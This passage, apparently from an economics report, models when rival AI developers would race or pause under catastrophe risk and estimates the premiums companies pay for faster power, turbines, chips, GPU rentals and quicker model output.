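Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year and another year of development would raise the hazard by one percentage point. If the hazard is already 5% a year, the firm stops when its profit growth falls to 6.7%. If the hazard is already 25%, the firm continues until growth falls to 2.9%. A higher existing hazard prolongs the race because a firm that already expects to lose everything has little to protect.

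### Slow detection and distrust

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote both men, studied two obstacles to such an agreement. A firm may not notice that its rival has stopped, and it may not trust its rival to stop.

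In one example used to study slow detection, the discount rate is 10%, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50%, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and the hazard is a constant 100%. If time is measured in years, that hazard means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. If each firm could see at once that the other had stopped, both would stop immediately. But if detection takes more than 15 years on average, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would fall behind while the danger continued. With a hazard barely above 50%, this threshold falls to about five years.

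Even five years is a long time for a company to overlook that its rival has stopped developing new models. Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next supposed that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If news takes two years on average, their equations give the following results for the same example:

- If each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster strikes.
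- Between 9% and 17%, they might stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17%, endless racing becomes unlikely. At 50%, two rational firms would race forever at most 4% of the time.

The firms in this example can avoid a race to disaster with so little trust only because racing is so deadly. If the hazard were 60% a year instead of 100%, they would need more trust, and would race unless each thought it at least 38% likely that the other was rational.

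Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If it takes more than 2.3 years to learn whether a rival has stopped, both firms can stop on an agreed date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than 0.6 years, a firm can stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow.

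Tan has a different worry about monitoring. A firm that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system before it loses, although a leader that can see its rival is years behind can relax and work on safety.

### Slowing down without stopping

Real developers can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to one, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the hazard rises or stays the same as the gap between capabilities and safety widens. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself, meaning it advances no faster than safety does.

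Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at rate a and lowers its rival's at rate b. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). Lasting restraint is possible only if the hazard is at least that large. (Because the hazard changes as firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

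In the example, a is 2, b is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so lasting restraint is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least 0.5. Below that level, racing is an equilibrium because either firm would gain by racing no matter what the other did.

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer that they both pace themselves. With a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm per unit of its current profits, and racing is worth 0.345. Yet racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm with a small lead would get only 0.340 if it slowed down until its rival caught up while the rival kept racing.

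This overlap continues up to a hazard of (1 − g)a, which is 1 in the example. Above that level, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Progress in safety makes restraint easier because firms give up less by keeping pace with it. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, restraint would be possible at a hazard of 0.2 or higher. If the hazard were also constant, racing would no longer be an equilibrium at hazards above 0.4.

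Companies also use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a rival can see what a firm has developed. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival races in response.

The effect of secrecy depends strongly on the hazard. In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that with a constant hazard of 0.9, restraint is possible with any lag up to about 0.61 units of time. At 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09. Below 0.5, restraint fails even with a very short lag, and at 1 or above, it is possible with any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the hazard is only just large enough to make restraint possible. They suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

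### Inferring fear from a speed premium

In Tan's winner-take-all game, the most a firm would pay for a scarce early slot is the value of leading minus the value of following. This equals pV − I, where p is the chance that the system is safe, and it doesn't include the cost of a disaster. If V is 10, p is 0.8 and I is 1, a developer would pay up to 7, whether it thought a disaster would cost it 20 or 20,000. A developer's willingness to pay a high price is therefore not evidence that it expects a catastrophe to be mild.

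A developer that thinks a catastrophe is likely will pay less for speed, because it may not survive to collect the prize. But it would also pay less if the prize were smaller. A developer that expects a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a prize of 10 would pay up to 3, and so would one that expects an 80% chance and a prize of 5. An analyst can't tell the two apart without other evidence about what they believe.

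Fear of a rival's unsafe AI can also raise the premium a developer will pay for speed. If the developer that would otherwise pay 7 thinks its rival has only a 60% chance of being safe, and that a disaster would cost 20, it will pay up to 11.

Outsiders could learn more from a premium if the developer expected its rival to hold back. If the developer held back too, nobody would deploy, so going ahead would be worth 7 − 0.2D to it. A developer that still paid to deploy sooner must believe that D, its loss from a disaster, would be less than 35. But outsiders rarely know what a company expects of its rivals, and a company that buys generators early can still decide not to deploy.

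A change in the premium is just as ambiguous. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, two firms with the same beliefs about danger could either race and pay heavily for speed or pace themselves and pay little. They might switch from racing to pacing because they came to trust each other, or because outside evaluators began reporting on their unreleased models. If premiums fell soon after such reporting began, while the supply of turbines and chips stayed the same, that would suggest that distrust of rivals had kept premiums high.

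## What do AI companies pay to get electricity and data centres sooner?

The best evidence of the premiums AI companies pay for speed comes from electricity. A company that wants to open a data centre can wait for a grid connection or pay to get power sooner by generating it on site, buying a site that already has power, or buying a place in a queue for equipment. Developers use "time to power" to mean the time from the decision to build a data centre until it has electricity. Cloud providers increasingly care more about time to power than about the cost of the power, according to *AI data-center expansion shifts focus to time-to-power* (Huang, 2026).

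Only a few of the known prices come from completed transactions. Most are analysts' estimates or statements by equipment makers, which have an interest in making demand look strong.

### How long each route takes

Connecting to the grid is usually the slowest way to get electricity. In late 2025 the utility AEP Ohio told its regional grid operator that it could not reliably serve any of the 13 gigawatts of new data centre demand in its area until the end of 2031, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). Orrick's *Powering Data Centers* (2025) reports waits of more than ten years in some regions of the UK. In Texas, large customers have asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, but an interim scheme for the first half of 2027 covers only 23 projects totalling 8.8 gigawatts, according to a newsletter from the company Keel Infra.

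The US federal energy regulator has ordered an overhaul of how data centres connect to the grid, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. If this shortens the waits, the premiums companies pay to get power sooner should fall.

The table gives Rabobank's estimates for the United States.

| Route | Wait | Purchase cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 36 to 84 months | varies |
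| Large gas plant | 36 to 84 months | $2,300 to $2,500 |
| Solar or wind | 18 to 36 months | $1,150 to $2,300 |
| Gas engines | 12 to 24 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Fuel cells | about 3 months | $3,000 to $4,000 |

The figure for the fuel cell wait comes from Oracle, and Rabobank warns that manufacturers can still make only limited numbers of them. Solar and wind farms need batteries or another source of power to run a data centre constantly. Gas engines are cheap and fairly quick to get, but a large campus can need hundreds of them, and they burn more fuel than a large plant would.

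At the midpoint of each range, fuel cells cost about $1,650 per kilowatt more than gas engines and arrive about 15 months sooner. For 100 megawatts, the extra cost is $165 million, or $11 million per month gained. Power is of no use until the building is finished, so a developer starting from an empty field may gain nothing by choosing fuel cells, while one with a finished building full of idle chips gains the whole 15 months.

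Another reason some buyers choose fuel cells is that they pollute less than engines and turbines, so they need less permitting. Oracle's Project Jupiter and a Nebius site in New Jersey both switched to fuel cells after permit delays, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

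### What on-site power adds to the bill

Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour and grid power costs $90 to $95. On-site power therefore costs $5 to $75 more per megawatt-hour. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so on-site power would add $4.4 million to $66 million to its yearly bill, or $0.4 million to $5.5 million a month.

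The premium per month gained also depends on how long the company keeps using the on-site plant. Suppose the building and its gas engines will be ready in 18 months and the grid connection in 60, so the company gains 42 months. If it switches to the grid when the connection is ready and sells the engines for the part of their cost it has not yet recovered, it pays the higher price only during those 42 months. Its speed premium is then $0.4 million to $5.5 million a month.

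If nobody wants the engines, the premium is higher. Rabobank assumes that the equipment costs $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, that the site needs 40% to 65% more capacity than it uses, and that the owner spreads the cost over ten years. On those assumptions, the equipment for 100 megawatts costs $210 million to $330 million, and about two-thirds of that would still be unrecovered after 42 months. Writing it off would raise the premium to between $3.6 million and $10.6 million a month. (The top of Rabobank's range may already include some of this cost, because the range allows for different periods of use.)

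If the company never switches and runs on its own power for ten years, it pays between $44 million and $657 million extra to gain the same 42 months, or $1.0 million to $15.6 million per month gained.

On-site projects can be late too. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. Yet they expect only about 3 gigawatts of US data centre capacity to be powered on site by the end of the year. If the engines in the example arrived a year late, the company would gain 30 months instead of 42, and the top of the ten-year range would rise to $22 million a month.

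The company also gets less reliable power. According to Holbrook and colleagues, projects with no grid connection plan to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time, which leaves them without it for about 88 or 9 hours a year. Adding a grid connection can cut those hours by about 90%. The premium should include the cost of the extra outages, but Rabobank's two prices don't account for it.

The gap also narrows when grid power becomes more expensive. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available. In its December 2025 auction, the price reached a legal cap of $333 per megawatt-day, up from $29 two years earlier. For a customer with constant demand, the increase is about $13 per megawatt-hour, enough to close the smallest gap in Rabobank's estimate. PJM estimated that the price would have been close to $530 without the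 cap.

Holbrook and colleagues put a higher value on speed than Rabobank does. They estimate that an on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, and argue that paying twice as much to open sooner is an easy decision. For a 100-megawatt site, doubling the budget would add $500 million, or $12 million for each month gained if the site opened 42 months sooner. This is the analysts' judgement of what buyers should accept, and there is no evidence that any buyer has paid it. The estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies that delay would cost such a site much more, at $42 million a month.

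### What it costs to hold a place in the queue

GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts by August 2026, with deliveries reaching into 2031, according to Jaffe (2026), writing for the energy training company EUCI. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by late October the company had 122 gigawatts under contract and was selling slots for 2032. Siemens Energy has no slots left before its 2028 financial year, and those for 2029 and 2030 are selling quickly, one of its executives told S&P Global.

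In SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*, Siemens Energy says its customers typically pay 10% to 15% of a gas turbine's price to reserve one for about six months while they decide whether to buy it. The company says more than 90% of them go on to buy.

A reservation fee can overstate the premium a buyer pays for speed, because the buyer may get much of it back. Under Maritime Electric's *Slot Reservation Agreement*, an unsigned draft, the Canadian utility would pay the manufacturer ProEnergy $6.24 million to reserve two turbines of about 50 megawatts each. If the utility bought them, the payment would count towards the price, so the reservation would cost it only the interest on that money. If it backed out, it would lose the payment and owe a cancellation fee of another $6.24 million.

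Suppose the reservation lasts six months, the interest rate is 8% and the buyer has a 10% chance of backing out. The expected cost is then about $1.5 million, nearly all of it from the chance of losing $12.5 million. In return, the buyer can wait before committing to the full price.

The draft doesn't guarantee a delivery date, and the buyer could not transfer its place without the manufacturer's consent. It also shows that a company may pay for a place in the queue even if it has no AI rival, because Maritime Electric needs turbines while they are scarce.

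GE Vernova's price increase also doesn't show how much buyers pay for speed. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in October 2026 that the company's orders for the year would be priced about 50% higher per kilowatt than in 2025. This figure comes from the seller, and changes in the mix of machines affect it. Ehsan reports that only about a fifth of the company's gas customers are buying for data centres, and the rest are mostly utilities and other traditional buyers. A utility that orders a turbine for 2032 pays the higher price without getting anything sooner. Measuring the speed premium would require knowing how much more GE Vernova charges for a turbine delivered in 2029 than for the same turbine delivered in 2032.

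Siemens Energy says it could have given more of its capacity to data centre customers willing to pay for faster delivery, but held some back for utilities and national power programmes. It expects to earn about €35 billion over more than 20 years from servicing its recent orders, so it doesn't want to depend on customers whose demand might disappear. If its account is accurate, the prices buyers paid understate what some would have paid for speed.

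Resale prices should give a better idea of what a place is worth, because the seller has no reason to favour long-term customers. In a rare resale with a known price, Net Power paid $40 million, or about $325 per kilowatt, which is 13% to 16% of the cost of a new turbine. That is close to Siemens Energy's reservation fee, but Net Power paid it on top of the price of the equipment. More resales may follow, since Holbrook and colleagues report that a market is emerging as projects with firm turbine orders fail.

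### Buying a site or a power company

A developer can avoid both queues by buying a power plant that already exists, and *Shortage of Turbines Drives Market for Second-Hand Market for AI Data Centers* (Duprey, 2026) reports that developers are doing this. *Built megawatts are setting the pace for AI* (Combined Cycle Journal) reports that investors are also buying land near large power sources to turn into data centre sites, and that owners of ready-to-use capacity can set their own price.

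Alphabet, Google's parent company, made the largest such purchase with a public price when it bought Intersect Power for $4.75 billion, in a deal that closed in March 2026. It got a data centre and power campus under construction in Haskell County, Texas, along with several gigawatts of other projects. Rabobank argues that much of the value lay in control of a site and its route to a grid connection. But the price also paid for land, equipment, staff and future projects. To work out the speed premium, an analyst would need to know what Intersect would have been worth if anyone could connect to the grid within a year.

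Other buyers pay for an earlier date through their electricity bills. The west Texas developer that ordered turbines early had secured about 4 gigawatts of turbines over three years, and its chief financial officer told Argus Media that this was "critical" to meeting Microsoft's target of 2028. New turbines now take up to seven or eight years to arrive, so a developer that ordered in 2026 might not have had power until 2034. Microsoft will buy the electricity under a 20-year contract at an undisclosed price, so it will probably pay any premium for the earlier date over those 20 years.

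### What leases reveal about delay

Many AI developers rent data centres from companies that build them. A lease could put an exact price on time, for example if the tenant pays the landlord a bonus for each month the data centre is finished early, or pays less rent for each month it is late. Landlords and tenants rarely publish these terms, and there is no reliable public figure for a typical early-delivery bonus.

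The penalties for delay are also smaller than tenants might like. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that landlords borrow heavily against the rent, so their lenders want it to be as certain as possible. If late power lets the tenant leave or stop paying, the lenders may not get their money back. The law firm therefore advises landlords to limit rent reductions and not to let tenants leave over restrictions on grid power. The penalty in such a lease reflects what the lenders will tolerate, and the tenant may lose far more from a delay than it gets back in rent.

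Contracts for on-site power tend to have stronger penalties for late delivery than contracts with utilities, according to Holbrook and colleagues. This is one reason buyers choose on-site power for large projects, so part of the higher price they pay is for certainty about the delivery date.

Some buyers, including at certain sites that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, sign one contract for the building and another for the power. If one is late, the buyer may have to pay for the other before it can use it. A company may accept this risk because it expects to open sooner, but the arrangement costs it extra only if there is a delay.

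### What buyers said they would pay

In an older survey by the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of the data centre developers and their largest tenants were willing to pay up to 50% more for electricity than they did at the time, according to Bisnow's *‘Grow At All Costs’*. The survey also found that 14% were willing to pay up to double for greener power, but that is mainly about pollution, so it isn't evidence of a willingness to pay for speed.

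At Rabobank's grid prices, a 50% increase would add about $46 per megawatt-hour, or $3.4 million a month for 100 megawatts. That is well within the range for on-site power, and many companies have since chosen to generate their own. But the respondents didn't have to spend anything to answer, and a company that wants utilities to serve it has a reason to overstate what it would pay. By Rabobank's estimate, electricity is only 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning a data centre, so paying 50% more for it would raise the total by 5% to 7.5%.

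The table puts the main figures on the same scale, assuming that on-site power gains 42 months and that Net Power's purchase saved the full six-year wait for a turbine. If the purchase saved less time, Net Power's premium per month was higher.

| What the buyer pays for | Premium per month gained, for 100 megawatts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas until the grid arrives, then resale of the engines | $0.4 million to $5.5 million | Calculated from Rabobank's estimates |
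| On-site gas for ten years | $1.0 million to $15.6 million | Calculated from Rabobank's estimates |
| Twice the usual budget for an on-site plant | $12 million | Judgement by Holbrook and colleagues |
| Electricity at 50% above the usual price | $3.4 million | Stated willingness in KPMG's survey |
| Net Power's place in the turbine queue | at least $0.5 million | Transaction |

The buyer in the table's only transaction was a power company, not an AI developer.

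### How xAI got power in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained time by taking a legal risk as well as by spending money. Its Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border. The power plant is on the other side, in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Holbrook and colleagues explain that this put the plant under Mississippi's permit rules instead of those of the Tennessee county that had permitted the turbines for xAI's first Memphis data centre. Mississippi let the company run turbines mounted on trailers for up to 12 months without an air permit, on the grounds that they were temporary. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

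xAI installed and ran 27 turbines between August and December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, that Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, describes. The first power may therefore have come within a month or two of the purchase of the site. By not waiting for the March approval, xAI got power from these turbines at least three to seven months earlier. It saved more if it would otherwise have started construction only after the approval, and it may have saved years compared with waiting for the grid.

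How much xAI paid is less clear. *US AI Data Center Insights*, a news digest, mentions a $2.8 billion gas turbine deal by SpaceX and xAI but doesn't give the number of turbines or their delivery dates. Using Holbrook and colleagues' typical cost, a power plant for one gigawatt of computing would cost about $5 billion. Neither figure shows how much xAI paid to get power sooner.

The NAACP argues that federal law required xAI to get permits before it built or ran the turbines, and to install the best available pollution controls. Holbrook and colleagues note that a federal rule from January 2026 confirms that emission standards apply to turbines above a certain size, which makes the exemption for portable machines doubtful. On October 19 a federal judge rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to stop the case. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi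 gas turbines* that xAI's attempt has also failed. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

If xAI loses the lawsuit, fines or new pollution controls could add to what it paid for speed. The plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, about 20 times the level at which a new plant normally needs a full federal review. This pollution may already be harming the health of people nearby, but a premium calculated from xAI's spending would leave that harm out.

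## What do buyers pay for faster chips, rented capacity and quicker model output?

Buyers also pay extra to get chips sooner. A company that designs chips can pay the factory to put its order first, and a developer that doesn't want to wait for its own chips can rent some that are already running. Rental prices are more useful than factory payments for measuring speed premiums, because several firms publish them and the same chip can have different prices for use today and delivery next year.

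### Rush orders at chip factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Making each one takes hundreds of steps over several months, and a batch of wafers (the silicon discs later cut into chips) spends much of that time queuing for machines. A rush order moves a batch to the front of the queues. The industry calls the most urgent rush orders super hot runs.

In July 2024, Chinese customers offered TSMC up to 40% extra for rush orders known as super hot runs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Received Urgent Orders from Chinese Clients* (2024). DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, also reported 40%, citing industry sources. The likely buyers included Bitmain, which makes machines for mining cryptocurrency, and Alibaba's chip unit. They were stockpiling in case relations between China and the United States worsened after the US presidential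 election, so their hurry came from a possible change in government policy rather than competition with other AI developers.

Zuhair reports in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic* that a later analysis by Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan put the premium at up to 100%. Zuhair took the figure, which comes without customer names, from a social media post. He assumes the customers include Nvidia and AMD, the main designers of AI chips. If so, the premium mostly reflects how much those two want to sell chips sooner, since both supply many competing developers. A rush order from Google, which designs its own AI chips and also builds models, would be better evidence of a race between developers.

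Neither figure comes with the time saved, so the premium per month cannot be calculated. A 100% premium is 50% of the normal price per month gained if a rush order saves two months, and 100% if it saves only one. TSMC also needs some compensation for rush orders, because constantly moving batches around makes a factory less efficient and mistakes more likely.

Some of the extra money may buy production capacity rather than speed. Nvidia's wave of super hot runs in 2023 brought TSMC's production lines for one type of chip to almost full use, according to DIGITIMES. Those lines had spare capacity before, so Nvidia was presumably paying only for speed. But TSMC now has more demand than it can meet, and a customer that refuses to pay extra may get no chips.

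A finished AI chip is worth far more than the silicon in it, so paying double for a wafer can make sense if it arrives sooner. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 and yields 60 chips. A 100% premium for faster delivery adds $300 to the cost of each chip. If the chip then rents for $3 an hour, it brings in $72 a day, so the premium pays for itself if the chip starts work about four days sooner. Even a company with no competitors would take that offer, provided it already had the memory and other parts needed to finish the chips.

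### How companies rent chips

Most rented AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Big cloud companies such as Amazon and smaller specialists called neoclouds rent them out, charging by the hour for each chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market into three parts.

| Type of rental | Length | Typical customers |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Under 3 months | Anyone who needs chips at once |
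| Mid-term | 3 months to about 3 years | Startups and smaller AI developers |
| Long-term | 4 to 5 years | The largest AI developers |

Short-term rentals include on-demand capacity, which has a posted price, and spot capacity, which is cheaper in normal times because the provider can take it back. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices. When demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price may not move for weeks, so SemiAnalysis recommends watching how much capacity is in use instead of the price.

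By March 2026, on-demand chips of every type had sold out, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot use of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. In April, the average B200 price on an index run by the data company Ornn was only $4.95 an hour. The customers paying $14 probably valued speed highly, although part of the difference may have paid for features of Amazon's service that neoclouds don't offer.

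Long-term contracts matter most for a race between developers. One contract can cover 100 megawatts of computing, or about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The companies most likely to be racing do most of their renting through these contracts, but the prices are the hardest for outsiders to see because developers negotiate them privately with the companies renting out the chips. Developers also affect the rest of the market when they renew leases on older chips that smaller customers would otherwise have rented.

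The hourly price can also leave out the cost of paying in advance. SemiAnalysis found that some smaller developers had started to prepay more than 20% of the price of contracts lasting four years or more. At 8% interest, paying 20% of a five-year contract up front, instead of spreading that 20% evenly over the five years, adds about 4% to the contract's cost.

### Capacity now and capacity later

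The speed premium on a rented chip is the difference between the price of renting it now and the price of renting it later. A high rent alone doesn't show that anyone is paying for speed, because a customer who starts next year will also pay rent.

Few companies that rent out chips advertise a price for next year, but the prices of contracts of different lengths imply one. The data company Silicon Data began publishing such estimates in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). It gives term rates, the prices of locking in a chip for a given period, and implied forward rates, the future prices that buyers and sellers seem to expect.

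The simplest version of the calculation uses only two contracts. Suppose a chip costs $4.00 an hour on a one-year contract and $3.50 an hour on a two-year contract. Two years at $3.50 cost as much as one year at $4.00 followed by another at $3.00, so the implied price for the second year is $3.00. A customer who needs the chip for one year would pay $1.00 an hour more to start now than to start in twelve months. Over the year, that adds up to $8,760 per chip, or $730 for each month gained.

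If a shortage added $2 an hour to the price in both years, the rent on a one-year contract would rise by 50%, but the premium for starting now would still be $730 a month.

The gap between this year's rental price and next year's can be wide for reasons other than competition. Newer chips usually do the same work more cheaply, so an old chip would rent for less next year even if nobody were in a hurry. A customer who starts now gives up that saving, which is a real cost of speed but has nothing to do with rivals. A provider may also discount a two-year contract because steady income makes it easier to borrow, which makes the implied price for the second year look too low and the speed premium too high.

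Silicon Data found that long contracts could even cost more than on-demand capacity, because some companies were desperate to secure chips for the future. Those companies were paying for certainty of supply, so the higher price doesn't show that they preferred to get their chips later. New customers also could not find a chip to rent at the advertised on-demand price, so prices from completed rentals are safer to use than advertised ones.

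Developers commit to renting capacity early because, according to the consulting firm BCG, those that rent too little may be unable to train their next model, serve new users or keep up with competitors. About 92% of new data centre capacity has a customer before it is built. The same fear leads companies to rent more than they need, and BCG cites an estimate that some business customers use as little as 5% of their chips' capacity. A developer may therefore sign early because it is worried about a rival or just because it is worried about running out of capacity.

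### How rents moved in 2026

The rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip still widely used by developers, fell from around $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, according to BCG. It then rose to $2.64 by April 2026, though many investors had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers and customers, found that rents on one-year contracts also rose, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March.

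Rental prices for newer chips rose much faster. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reported that the B200's price on Ornn's index went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. The table adds Ornn's figures for late November, taken from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe. The peak prices are calculated from the percentage falls in that report.

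| Chip | April 2026 | Autumn peak | 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $3.15 | about $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 |
| B200 | $4.95 | about $9.90 (8 November) | $9.07 |
| B300 | – | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 |

The price of a B200 more than quadrupled between early March and early November, while the price of an H100 hardly rose. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an average of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53.

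An H200 costs more than twice as much as an H100, which is strange because it has the same processor with more memory. Part of the difference may come from how the price indexes work. BCG warns that they collect and adjust prices differently, so the same chip on the same day can have a very different price on each. An analyst tracking speed premiums should use the same index for every chip and every date.

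Tunguz noticed that every major model release since September 2025 coincided with a jump in B200 prices or came just before one. Rival developers could be hurrying to rent more chips in response to a release, or the model's own developer could need more chips to serve customers rushing to try it. Major releases are now so frequent that many jumps would fall near one by chance. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the price rise in early 2026 to use of existing models, especially coding agents and image and video generators.

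### Falling rents and spare servers

Chip rents seemed to start falling in late November. SpaceX, whose AI unit runs the Memphis data centres, rents chips to Anthropic, Google and many smaller customers. According to SpaceX资讯, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

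Small customers had been paying SpaceX roughly $3 to $5 an hour more than Anthropic and Google did, and the cut removed nearly all of that difference. Cailianshe calls the difference a scarcity premium. Part of it was probably a premium for speed, because small customers could have waited for the shortage to ease. But the leading developers weren't the ones paying it, so its decline doesn't show that they are in less of a hurry.

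Supply is the more likely explanation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which should leave more for other buyers. SpaceX has a particular reason to cut its prices first. Either side can end its main contracts on 90 days' notice, so it could soon have many idle chips.

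The H200 offer comes close to a direct price for avoiding a wait. A developer that wanted 50,000 H200s for a three-month training run would pay $715 million at Ornn's price of $6.53 and about $548 million at SpaceX's price. If SpaceX's chips became available two months later, starting now at Ornn's price would cost an extra $84 million for each month gained. That is more than five times the highest estimate in the previous section for 100 megawatts of on-site power, and a cluster of this size would probably draw somewhat less than 100 megawatts.

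The true figure could be much lower. No developer could count on finding 50,000 chips at once at the index price, and SpaceX may be offering a discount for a large block. The offer also reflects SpaceX's guess about where H200 rents are heading. Still, a modest difference in hourly rent adds up quickly across a large cluster.

Prices for longer leases may have fallen further than prices for short ones. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the outlet that prices for some long-term leases fell 30% to 40% within a few weeks. Ornn's prices fell 9% to 24% over a similar period.

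If those figures are right, the premium for having chips now may have grown while rents were falling, so falling rents alone don't show that speed was getting cheaper. Suppose a chip cost $10 an hour for use now and $8 an hour for later use. If the price for use now fell by 10% and the price for later use fell by 35%, they would become $9.00 and $5.20, and the gap would widen from $2.00 to $3.80. A multi-year lease is only a rough guide to the price of later capacity, because it covers the present too.

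Some developers have more chips than they can use. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers describe AI startups quietly looking for companies to rent their spare servers. One of these startups is well known and earns tens of millions of dollars a month, according to Faisal. Developers need far more chips during a training run than between runs, but they pay rent throughout. One broker expects more of them to sublet between runs.

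Subletting is poor evidence of a surplus, though. A renter may sublet chips because it doesn't need them or because someone else will pay more than they are worth to it. Renters were also dividing up and subletting their clusters in the spring, when SemiAnalysis could hardly find a chip to rent. Unlike then, prices are now falling.

Anthropic's decision to give up 50,000 older chips is also hard to interpret. It could suggest that the company felt less pressure, but Anthropic may just be replacing old chips with better ones. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that it recently took over other capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought and didn't need.

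Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputes that its GPU rents are falling overall. He says in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer are getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. Gavin Baker, an early investor in Nvidia, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) that companies looking for at least 1,024 chips can't find enough even when they offer more than November's prices.

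Both men profit when demand for chips looks strong, so their statements need checking against completed rentals. But the distinction they draw is important, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results over fast connections, whereas many smaller jobs can run on a few machines. If rents for large clusters keep rising while other rents fall, an index that averages them could miss the part of the market where developers compete to build the next model. Even a separate index for large clusters would not measure the race alone, since they are also useful for answering customers.

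### Faster answers from a model

Anthropic charges much more for the fast mode of Claude Code, its programming tool, than for the normal mode, and OpenAI sells priority access. In an interview summarised by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explained that these prices arise because the provider has to choose between answering each user quickly and answering many at once.

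A chip works most efficiently when it handles many requests together, because it can load each part of the model from memory once and use it for all of them. But each user waits longer when the chip handles more requests at a time. To answer faster, the provider puts fewer requests on the chip, so each request has to cover a larger share of the chip's cost. Part of the higher price for faster output therefore covers the provider's extra cost, which it would have to charge for even if customers were only slightly impatient.

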